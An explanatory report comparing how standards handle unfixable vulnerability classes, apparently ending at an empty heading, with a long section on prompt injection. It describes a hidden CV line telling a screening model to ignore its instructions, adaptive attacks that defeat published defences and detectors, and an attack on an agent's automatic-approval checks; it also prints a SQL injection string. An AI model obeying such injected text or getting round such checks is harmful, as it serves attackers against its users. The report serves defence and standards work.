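# How security standards have handled vulnerability classes without a complete fix, and what that means for prompt injection

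## What does it mean for a vulnerability class to have no complete fix?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a language model, in which text the model reads makes it act on an attacker's instructions. The attacker may type that text directly or plant it in an email or web page that the model reads later, which is called indirect injection. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that there is a good chance nobody will ever properly mitigate it. Security standards bodies already have decades of experience managing weaknesses they could not remove. Three of these are useful comparisons for prompt injection: phishing, data leaks caused by processors running instructions before it is clear they are needed, and errors in code that handles memory unsafely.

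### Single flaws and whole classes

A vulnerability is a specific flaw in a specific product that an attacker can exploit. A vulnerability class is the set of vulnerabilities that share an underlying cause. Two public lists cover these separately. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each disclosed vulnerability its own identifier, while CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists the types of weakness behind them. For example, SQL injection, an attack on databases, is listed as CWE-89, and each SQL injection vulnerability disclosed in a product gets its own CVE identifier.

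An update can fix one vulnerability without eliminating its class, because the same mistake exists in other products and will recur in new code. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI therefore ask manufacturers, in *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), to put an accurate CWE entry on each CVE record so that customers can see which kind of mistake a vendor keeps making.

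### SQL injection, a class with a fix

SQL is the language in which many applications put questions to a database. Suppose a website looks up a customer's balance by name, and its programmer builds the query by joining pieces of text:

```
"SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = '" + name + "'"
```

A customer who types `tom` gets Tom's balance. An attacker types `tom' or '1'='1` instead, and the database receives this:

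```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark after `tom` closes the name early, so the rest of the input becomes part of the query. Since 1 always equals 1, every row meets the condition and the database returns everyone's balance.

The remedy is a parameterised query. The programmer writes the whole query in advance, with a placeholder where the name will go, and hands over the name separately:

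```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?
```

Given the same hostile input, the database now searches for a customer whose name is, character for character, `tom' or '1'='1`. It finds none and returns nothing. (The example adapts one in OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a free guide from a non-profit group for software security. The quotation marks around the name in the unsafe version are an addition, because the attack string needs them to work.)

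A complete fix makes every attack of the class impossible wherever developers apply it. The parameterised query is a complete fix for SQL injection, and it does not require the programmer to guess what an attacker might type. Developers cannot apply it everywhere, though. A placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column, so OWASP recommends that the program choose those names from a fixed list of permitted ones. A fix also does not protect software whose developers never adopted it. MySQL, a widely used database, added support for parameterised queries in 2004, and CISA and the FBI were still urging developers to use them twenty years later.

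### Measures short of a fix

A mitigation makes attacks of a class rarer, harder or less harmful without ruling them out. Many programmers tried to mitigate SQL injection by cleaning the input, for instance by escaping each quotation mark so that the database would read it as plain text. CISA and the FBI call such cleaning brittle and hard to enforce at scale, and say attackers can frequently bypass it. A filter that stops 99 attempts in 100 may be well worth having, but it is still a mitigation, because the attacker chooses the attempts and can keep making them.

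The agencies often use "mitigation" more loosely, for any measure that helps, including parameterised queries, so readers can't rely on the label to tell how much a measure achieves.

A compensating control is a safeguard around a flaw that remains. OWASP gives the example of a login page, which needs to read usernames and passwords from the database but never to change them. If the page's database account is read-only, an attacker who gets an injection through cannot use that account to alter or delete anything. In another OWASP example, an application must store passwords in readable form for legal reasons. The designer can block access to the table itself and expose only a scrambled version of each password, so a successful attacker can steal only the scrambled versions.

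NIST, the American standards agency, defines a *compensating security control* more narrowly, as one that an organisation uses in place of a recommended control and that gives equivalent or comparable protection. This definition only works if there is an adequate recommended control to replace. A vulnerability class with no fix may not have one, so this report uses the term for any safeguard that stands in for removing the flaw, including one that protects less well than removal would.

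A vulnerability class with no complete fix leaves *residual risk*, which NIST defines as the portion of risk left once security measures are in place. Someone has to accept that risk, and they should know about it. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, says that developers who find a security threat they cannot resolve must inform the organisations that run the system, and those organisations must inform users. It also states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls.

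### Three ways to lack a fix

Vulnerability classes that have no complete fix lack one for different reasons, and the reason affects what a standard can usefully require. The three-way division below was made for this comparison and does not come from a standards body.

**No fix is known for the component.** On present evidence, prompt injection belongs in this category. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and, as David C argues, has no inherent means of telling them apart. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, a 2026 preprint by Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, compares prompt injection with older attacks in which a system treated data as commands. It lists a remedy for each older attack but only "(open)" for prompt injection. David C calls a permanent gap "very possible", while the preprint states flatly that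 nobody can enforce the separation between instructions and data inside the model. It cites measurements in which neither prompting nor further training reliably produced that separation. This is good evidence about current models, but it does not settle what a differently designed one could do.

**A fix is known, but it is costly to apply to existing systems.** The main example is memory-unsafe code. Languages such as C and C++ make the programmer manage memory, and a mistake can let a program write past the space it allocated or keep using an object after freeing its memory. Attackers exploit such mistakes to steal data or take control of the machine. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Swift prevent these errors by design. In *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), CISA and the National Security Agency call moving to such languages the most comprehensive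 mitigation for the class.

The difficulty is the code already in use. *A method to assess 'forgivable' vs 'unforgivable' vulnerabilities*, published by Britain's NCSC in January 2025, scores eleven kinds of remedy from 1 to 3 for cost, familiarity and technical feasibility, giving totals from 3 (easy) to 9 (hard). Checking input scored 3, while choice of programming language scored 8, the highest of the eleven. The scores are meant to assume a new product, with cost and difficulty rising steeply for an old one, but the paper is not quite consistent, because its feasibility score for language choice draws on the example of the Chrome browser, which has millions of lines of C++ to migrate. Either way, the ranking seems right. ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* reported that the American agencies also accept that switching languages is not always possible for older systems, existing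 code and components from other suppliers.

The NCSC calls a vulnerability "unforgivable" if an easy remedy would have prevented it. Its worked example, a case of SQL injection, is unforgivable by this rule. Use-after-free, the error of using an object whose memory the program has given up, would count as forgivable, because the only remedy on the NCSC's list is a different programming language. The table by Narisetty and colleagues also overstates how well past vulnerabilities were fixed. For buffer overflows, another memory error, it lists bounds checks and memory areas from which the processor refuses to run code under "what fixed it". Yet writing outside the allotted memory ranked first in the 2023 list of most dangerous weaknesses that the NCSC used, with 70 cases in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited.

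Speculative-execution side channels partly fit this group. A side channel reveals secrets through timing or physical behaviour instead of output. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions it will need, runs them early, and discards the results if the guess was wrong. The discarded work can leave traces in the processor's fast local memory, and a hostile program can infer secrets by timing how quickly data comes back. Researchers published the first of these attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, in January 2018. Designers can correct some variants in new chips, but they cannot change the circuits of chips already in use, and giving up speculation altogether would make processors much slower.

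**The flaw lies in human judgment.** Phishing is the best-known form of social engineering, the manipulation of people to get past security. An attacker sends a message that appears to come from a bank, a colleague or a supplier to get someone to type a password into a fake site, open a harmful file or approve a payment. A product update doesn't change how people judge the messages they read. Phishing is a "vulnerability" only in a loose sense, because it doesn't require a flaw in any product, but standards have had to deal with it alongside technical weaknesses and with many of the same tools.

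### What counts as a standard

"Standard" serves here as a loose name for four kinds of document, which differ a good deal in how far they bind anyone.

Law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agree. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act is one example.

A certifiable standard sets requirements against which an independent body can check an organisation or product. ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security management, is a familiar example. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes such standards but leaves certification to outside bodies. Certification is voluntary except in some industries where, ISO notes, a law or contract requires it.

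The ETSI standard on AI is close to this group. It is voluntary, so it binds only those who undertake to follow it, even though much of it uses "shall", which marks a requirement in ETSI's drafting, where "should" marks a recommendation. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has "None" in the field for related directives or regulations. The standard's status is easy to overrate because ETSI is one of only three bodies that the EU recognises as European standards organisations, according to ETSI (2026), and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting standard.

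Government guidance, such as the alerts and papers from CISA and the NCSC, carries no penalty. It influences suppliers through the agency's reputation and through customers who ask about it. It can also become more formal or binding over time. The ETSI standard builds on earlier guidelines from the NCSC and CISA and on a British government code of practice, as techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* records. In early 2025 the NCSC was preparing another code, for software vendors, that would be voluntary at first but might not stay so, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Calls on Vendors to Eradicate “Unforgivable” Vulnerabilities*.

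The industry catalogues, which include CVE, CWE and OWASP's lists of leading risks, supply names and rankings but are not binding. They matter because the other documents draw on them. For example, the NCSC based its scoring exercise on CWE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, so the exercise would not have covered a weakness missing from that list.

### Training, compensating controls and architecture

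Standards have responded to these classes in three main ways, all of which have been used against SQL injection. Training is meant to change what people do, for example by teaching programmers to write parameterised queries. Compensating controls limit the damage when people or software fail, as a read-only database account does. Architectural changes make the dangerous act impossible, or at least no longer the easy option. CISA and the FBI urge manufacturers to make this kind of change by giving their programmers libraries in which the safe query is the default.

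ETSI's current standard for AI already has versions of the first two. It requires organisations to include AI security in staff training, and to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires.

Whether a measure is a compensating control or a change of architecture depends on what one counts as the product. Suppose a company has an assistant that reads invoices, and a separate program between the assistant and the bank blocks any payment to an unknown account. The language model is as easy to fool as before, so the program is a compensating control for the model, but it changes the architecture of the company's whole system. If the program has no gaps, it prevents all payments to unknown accounts. A hidden instruction in an invoice could still make the assistant give its user a false summary of the invoice.

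## Why is prompt injection said to have no fix, and what do standards ask for?

In his NCSC post, David C doubts that anyone will find an equivalent of the parameterised query for language models. He explains why with the example of a recruiter who uses a model to sort job applications. The recruiter's software sends the model an instruction to assess whether a CV meets the job's requirements, followed by the CV. One candidate has added hidden text that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, it has treated data as an instruction, and the candidate has changed the result without any access to the recruiter's system.

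### One stream of tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word or part of a word. The recruiter's software joins the instruction and the CV into one prompt, so the hidden line becomes more tokens in the same sequence as the instruction. The model calculates a likely next token from everything in the prompt, adds it to the end, and repeats until the answer is complete. The software can put labels around the CV to mark it as data, but the labels are also tokens, and only the model's training makes it likely to treat the CV as data.

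David C argues that parameterised queries work because a database engine already distinguishes instructions from data, whereas a language model only predicts the next token and makes no such distinction. Defences that detect attacks, train the model to prefer its instructions, or mark text as data all try to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it. He calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because developers who treat prompt injection as another form of it will expect too much from these defences.

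He is right to hedge the conclusion with "may never", because the last step of the argument is weaker than the others. A model might learn to separate instructions from data even though nobody built the separation in, much as models have learned grammar. But it would be hard to show that a model had learned this, because an attacker can phrase the same demand in endless ways and nobody can test them all. A trained tendency therefore doesn't provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does.

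Others have reached similar views. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in a more hopeful answer, conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review of research on AI agents, limit themselves to the present: current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. (An agent is a system in which a language model takes actions, such as sending emails or running code, as well as producing text.)

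### The confused deputy

David C would rather treat prompt injection as a case of the *confused deputy*, a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that turns source code into software. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory, where it recorded usage statistics. It also let users choose a file for its debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the billing records.

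Hardy's remedy was to require a user who names a file to also give the compiler a capability, which is a right to write to that file. The compiler uses that right instead of its own, so a user who has no right to the billing file can't make the compiler write to it.

This works only if the program can track who asked for what. The compiler can, because it receives the user's file name separately from its own settings. When a model reads an email and then requests a bank payment, the whole prompt has shaped the request, so the surrounding software cannot reliably tell whether it came from the user or the email. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that designers can only reduce the risk and the damage. For any tool the model can use, they should plan for the worst that an attacker with direct access to that tool could do.

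Software outside the model can still enforce permissions based on where a request came from. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. A stranger who sends an email has no right to pay money out of the company's account, so a model that reads strangers' emails should not have the payment tool. This restriction makes the assistant less useful. David C also accepts that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

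### Defences against attackers who adapt

Most published defences against prompt injection scored well when their inventors tested them, but those tests usually replayed a fixed list of known attacks that didn't adapt to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against attackers who did adapt. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its automated attackers repeatedly proposed attacks, observed how the defended system responded, and built the next round on the attempts that came closest to succeeding. The team also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked defences by hand.

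Some of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting separates trusted text from the rest with special markers, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attacks from the fixed list succeeded in as few as 1% of cases, but the adaptive attack succeeded in more than 95% against both defences.

Training models to resist injection worked no better. Attacks from the same fixed list reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained on examples of injection, but the adaptive attack raised that rate to 96%. Against StruQ, another trained defence, the adaptive attack succeeded in every case the team tried.

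Detectors are separate models that screen the main model's inputs or outputs. The adaptive attack got past three of the four detectors in more than 90% of cases and past the fourth, PIGuard, in 71%. Many of the texts that got through were not obviously harmful, so a detector strict enough to block them would also block a lot of legitimate text.

The remaining defences rely on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly cannot predict. MELON, for instance, runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions. The attack succeeded against it in 76% of cases, and in 95% once the attacker knew the design. On a subset of the tests, human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

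These rates show whether a determined attacker can find a way through, and they probably overstate how often a typical one would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and, in the tests of detectors, the detector's own confidence scores. An attacker who sends one email and never learns what happened to it has a harder task. In addition, two of the twelve defences mainly address jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model. The team still considers detectors worth having against unsophisticated attacks. The study mainly undermines confidence in near-zero scores on fixed lists of attacks, which were poor predictors of how a defence would hold up.

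The paper points to a more promising kind of training, used in image recognition, in which the trainer generates new attacks against the model as it learns. This protected image-recognition models, but only against the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI has since tried something similar. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI trains alongside defending models. OpenAI rewards the attacker for causing genuine failures and the defenders for resisting attacks while still finishing their task. In a test against GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of the scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol, which trained on GPT-Red's attacks, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

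The first figure counts scenarios with indirect attacks and the second counts single attempts at direct ones, so the two can't be read as a before and after. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

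### Success rates in 2026

Models have become harder to attack. Syed and colleagues cite an early benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which attackers hijacked an agent built on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, about a quarter of the time. Most of the 2026 figures are lower, but they range from zero to about 80%, partly because they measure different things.

The simplest rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026), a study from the security firm Gray Swan AI and others, reports this rate for a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. Every model failed at least sometimes, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The total includes both clumsy and skilled attempts.

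Other tests give the attacker several tries and check whether at least one works. Anthropic did this in the system card (a developer's report on its own testing of a model) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The test drew on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks over 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the passage reporting that an attacker had a 0.2% chance of success with one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. The fifteen-attempt figure was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

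OpenAI reports a failure rate of 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic reports 20%, but both can be correct because the tests differ. OpenAI's figure covers single direct attempts by the attacking model whose methods Sol had trained on. Anthropic's figure allows the attacker fifteen tries, using indirect attacks from another source. Each company published the test that makes its own product look better, so a buyer should want to see both.

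Even a very low success rate per attempt matters when attackers can try many times. At 0.2%, someone who sends 10,000 emails to such agents could expect about 20 successes, if the emails were as good as the benchmark's attacks. Repeated attempts against a single target also help the attacker. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance, a hundred attempts would produce at least one success about 99% of the time, so some scenarios evidently resist much better than others.

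Success rates also depend on the setting. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reported. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and a series of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Extra safeguards lowered the second figure only to 57.1%. In a coding test of the later Opus 4.8, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, and safeguards cut that to 2.09%, according to VentureBeat. The two models' coding results may come from different tests, so they don't establish that the newer model was weaker.

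In Anthropic's best-known result, reported by The Space Lab, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with safeguards on, while 3.7% succeeded without them. Zero failures in 129 independent trials would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%, and that estimate assumes future attackers resemble those in the test.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of Claude Code, its programming agent, in a mode that replaces requests for the user's approval with automatic checks. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then made a targeted attack that succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample. He set up a website so that the agent's own reasonable-looking steps led it to run his code, without giving it any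 harmful instruction. It is debatable whether this counts as prompt injection, but a filter that looks for hidden instructions would have found none.

The developers' latest figures continue the earlier pattern. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The model therefore failed against one direct attack in 10,000 and about one in 35 of the indirect attacks, which an agent meets when it reads outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) found the same gap in the previous generation. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), although Anthropic says the model is more likely than earlier ones to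 follow some malicious instructions.

Security vendors publish much more alarming numbers, which need to be read with the same care. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is a benchmark of long office tasks, and the company claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports Cisco's headline figure of 88%, which comes from conversations in which the attacker is the user and keeps rephrasing a refused request. That is closer to jailbreaking, so the figure doesn't show how often a poisoned web page would succeed.

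### What the documents require

David C sets out four steps for organisations that build on language models. They should make developers, security teams and the people responsible for the risk aware that prompt injection will remain a risk. They should design the system so that software with no language model in it limits what the model can do. They should make attacks harder, for example by marking outside text as data. He warns, though, against blocking known phrases and against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Finally, they should monitor the system, because an attacker will probably need several tries and a run of failed tool calls may give early warning.

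He matched these steps to TS 104 223, a technical specification that ETSI published in April 2025. ETSI adopted a later version as a European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025, the day his post appeared. The standard's provisions are more formal than the NCSC's advice but less specific to prompt injection. The standard mentions indirect prompt injection only in its introduction. For threat analysis, it lists other attacks for developers to consider, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious examples in a model's training data.

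Prompt injection still comes under the standard's general terms. ETSI requires developers and operators to ensure their systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks", and defines such attacks broadly enough to include a hidden line in a CV. Nobody can currently meet this requirement in full if it is read literally. But ETSI acknowledges elsewhere that risk will remain, which suggests a looser reading in which developers must make a serious effort and document the remaining risk. The standard also requires security testing before release and contingency plans for risks that no update can remove. It sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so an agent that fails once in 35 attempts and one that fails once in 10,000 could both comply.

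OWASP again ranked prompt injection first in its latest list of leading risks for language-model applications, published on 4 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that recorded incidents alone would not have put it in the top ten. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clean cases reach public databases. That may be right, but there would also be few recorded cases if attackers were finding easier targets elsewhere.

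OWASP's advice does not depend on the ranking. It tells designers to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. According to SC Media, which produced its article in partnership with OWASP, OWASP also tells designers to keep passwords out of the model's hidden instructions and not to rely on those instructions as the only control over who may do what.

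NIST has offered the least so far. It plans a set of *overlays*, each of which adapts its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to one kind of AI system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed uses, including language-model assistants, single agents and groups of agents. (The project's name said "AI Systems" until October 2026, when NIST changed it to comply with an executive order.) Abaya, writing for the technology firm Pellera, expects the assistant overlay to deal with prompt injection, based on the concept paper of August 2025. More than a year after that paper, only the overlay for predictive AI has even an outline, which NIST (2026) released as a discussion draft in January.

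The table sorts the main demands by the three kinds of response. The sorting is a judgement made for this comparison, and some measures could go in more than one column.

| Document | Training | Compensating controls | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NCSC's four steps, by David C | Teach developers, security teams and risk owners that the risk will remain | Mark outside text as data; log inputs, outputs and tool calls; respond to failed calls | Constrain the model's actions with ordinary software; lower its privileges while it reads a stranger's text |
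| The European standard from ETSI | Keep all staff aware of AI threats; train developers in secure design | Limit permissions; check inputs; log actions; tell operators and users about unresolved threats | Design systems to withstand attack, with no particular design specified |
| OWASP's 2026 list, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it | None mentioned | Give agents fewer tools, with narrower functions and permissions | Assume the instruction boundary will fail, and limit what the model and its outputs can reach |
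| Overlays for language models and agents from NIST | Not yet drafted | Not yet drafted | Not yet drafted |

Most of the training is for people who build or run these systems. OpenAI, which describes prompt injection as a form of social engineering, also advises users. Its *Understanding prompt injections* recommends that they limit an agent's access to data, give it narrow tasks, and check the details before approving an action, but concedes that this may not prevent every attack.

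The most specific advice on architecture comes from non-binding documents. The NCSC and OWASP both tell designers to expect the model to fail and to contain the failure with other software. ETSI's document, the only formal standard of the four, leaves the choice of design open. Timing may partly explain this, since ETSI published its first version in April 2025, only about a month after researchers at Google and ETH Zurich released a paper that David C counts among the first major works on containing prompt injection by design.

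## Does training people to recognise phishing work?

In the best field experiments, training reduced clicks on phishing emails slightly or not at all. The two largest began in 2019 and 2023, years after standards first required security awareness training. The standards mostly require organisations to provide training and keep records of it, without specifying how well staff must resist phishing.

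### What the standards require

Control AT-2 in SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of controls, covers awareness training. The current text appears in *Awareness and Training (AT)* from FedRAMP, the American programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies. AT-2 requires an organisation to train all users of its systems when they start and at intervals it chooses, keep the content up to date, and draw on lessons from past incidents. AT-4 requires it to keep training records for each person.

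An optional extension of AT-2 adds training in recognising and reporting social engineering, which includes phishing, according to myctrl.tools' *AT-2(3) Social Engineering And Mining*. The U.S. Department of Education's *Awareness and Training Standard* (2023) applies this extension only to systems where a breach would have moderate or high impact. NIST's catalogue also has controls for practical exercises and for reporting training results to chosen staff, but neither is in FedRAMP's baselines, the sets of controls it expects from cloud providers.

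An auditor can check most of this from documents. AT&T's *Awareness and Training High Impact* (2018), which follows an older version of the catalogue, tells assessors to examine the policy, curriculum and training materials, and to interview people in the organisation. A company with complete records could pass even if its training hadn't changed anyone's behaviour.

ISO/IEC 27001 requires people who work for an organisation to know its security policy, how they contribute to security, and what may happen if they don't comply. Its annex of controls adds regularly updated training suited to each person's job, and ISO/IEC 27002 gives advice on providing it. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. Auditors can inspect records and ask staff what they know, but the standard sets no minimum rate at which staff must spot phishing.

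The most specific rule is in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, which applies to businesses that handle payment-card data. They must train staff on hiring and at least once every 12 months, according to WithPCI's *12.6.3 Personnel receive security awareness training*, a copy of the requirement on an independent website. Since 31 March 2025 that training has had to cover phishing and social engineering. Assessors must examine the training content and verify that it includes both topics, according to WithPCI's *12.6.3.1 Security awareness training includes awareness of threats and vulnerabilities*. The standard's guidance also suggests periodic tests of how many employees report phishing as good practice, but the standard does not require them.

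PCI DSS requires both training and technical measures against phishing. WithPCI reproduces a note that meeting one requirement does not satisfy the other.

NIST's guide to building a training programme, SP 800-50 Rev. 1 (September 2024), advises organisations to analyse what their staff need, design and deliver the training, and assess whether it works. It is guidance, so an auditor can enforce it only if a contract or internal policy adopts it.

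These requirements affect what organisations buy. *Anti-Phishing Training Does Not Work* (2025), an early version of a study by Andrew Rozema and James Davis, attributes spending on phishing training partly to compliance. Grant Ho, a computer scientist who studied such training at a Californian hospital system, told the University of Chicago that insurers and regulators often require annual courses, but that these requirements are "probably not providing good value in their current form".

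### The San Diego trial

Ho's study took place at UC San Diego Health, which already gave its staff a compulsory annual online course and *embedded training*. In embedded training, an employer sends simulated phishing emails and shows a lesson to anyone who clicks the link.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of simulated phishing sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. The organisation used ten emails and sent each employee one a month. It randomly assigned staff to a control group or one of four training groups. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those in the training groups who clicked saw either a static page or an interactive exercise, with either general advice or advice about the email that had fooled them.

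The annual course made no measurable difference. Everyone had to take it, so Ho and colleagues had no untrained group and compared people who had taken it recently with people who had taken it long ago. Both groups clicked at about the same rate. This comparison would miss a benefit that lasted all year without fading, but that seems unlikely, because earlier studies found that gains on security quizzes had disappeared after four to five months.

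Embedded training had a small effect. Averaging the paper's results across the ten emails gives a click rate of 13.76% for the control group and 12.04% for the trained groups. The study's widely reported figure of 1.7% is the difference between these rates, or 1.7 fewer clicks for every 100 emails. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* says that training reduced the likelihood of clicking by 2%, which could be misread as a relative reduction. In a statistical model that adjusted for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures, trained staff had 9.5% lower odds of clicking.

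More than three-quarters of training sessions lasted less than a minute, and between 37% and 51%, depending on the format, ended immediately. Staff formally completed only 24% of sessions. They were about as likely to complete a repeat session as a first one, so boredom with repeated lessons probably doesn't explain the low completion rate.

The interactive format did look better. Among people assigned to it, those who had completed the exercise at least once were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who hadn't. The trial randomly assigned the format but not who finished it, so those who finished may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues argue that the exercise itself probably helped, since people who completed the static lesson showed no similar advantage. That argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because finishing the exercise required answering every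 question, while finishing the static lesson required only a click at the bottom of the page. The exercise may therefore have selected more strongly for careful people.

The trial covered one organisation and counted clicks, not stolen passwords. The control group's error page may have made some people suspicious, which would make training look slightly less useful than it was. Even so, random assignment and a large sample make the trial much stronger evidence than a company's report that its click rate fell after training.

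### Why the email matters more than the click rate

Reports of falling click rates are hard to interpret because the rate depends heavily on the email. In San Diego, 1.82% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook password, while 30.80% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in December could report a 94% fall in its click rate even if nobody had learned anything.

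NIST developed the *Phish Scale* to help organisations account for this. The person running an exercise counts the cues that might expose the email, such as spelling mistakes or a sender's address that doesn't match the displayed name. They then score how well the email's story fits the recipients' work and circumstances. An email with few cues and a convincing story is rated very difficult. The same click rate therefore means something different for an obvious fake than for a plausible message from the personnel department.

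The scale relies on judgment, and a phishing email's story may fit one department but not another. The scale also can't separate the effect of training from other changes over time; that still requires an untrained comparison group. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) used the scale in a study of training and found no benefit. An earlier poster on the work, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), describes a study of about 4,000 people at a financial technology company, which suggests that the lack of benefit is not confined to hospitals.

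### Two studies from ETH Zurich

An earlier experiment found that embedded training can make people more likely to fall for phishing. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a study with a large company, which sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half the employees were eligible for a training page if they fell for an email. The researchers counted *dangerous actions*, such as entering a password on the fake site or enabling macros (small programs inside documents). The half eligible for training performed 2,730, compared with 2,155 in the other half.

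The researchers used a questionnaire to look for an explanation. Among respondents who remembered the training page, 43% said the page made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the company had just stopped a real attack. This explanation is tentative because only 151 of the 1,000 people approached completed the questionnaire. The experiment tested only a page that employees could close, so it provides little evidence about compulsory lessons.

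Warnings at the top of suspicious emails worked much better. Employees who saw a short warning took about two-thirds fewer dangerous actions than those who saw none, and a more detailed warning was not significantly better. These results may overstate the benefit, because the company added warnings only to simulated phishing. With real email, warnings would sometimes appear on legitimate messages, and staff might start to ignore them.

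*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment with 4,554 employees that did find a benefit from embedded training. The company sent three simulated phishing emails over about six weeks. Among people who fell for at least one, about 10 of 127 in the control group fell for all three, compared with about 1 of 151 who received training. The difference was statistically significant, but it rests on few people and a short period.

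The lesson itself seems to have contributed little. Another group got no lesson after a first failure, only an email, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. Only about 2 of the 136 people in that group fell for all three emails. Lain and colleagues conclude that training works mainly by reminding people about phishing, and that people fall for it more through inattention than ignorance. This fits the interviews, in which even employees who had failed repeatedly said they found little new in the material. Neither compulsory training after two failures nor chocolates for reporting the emails produced a significant improvement.

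### The case for training

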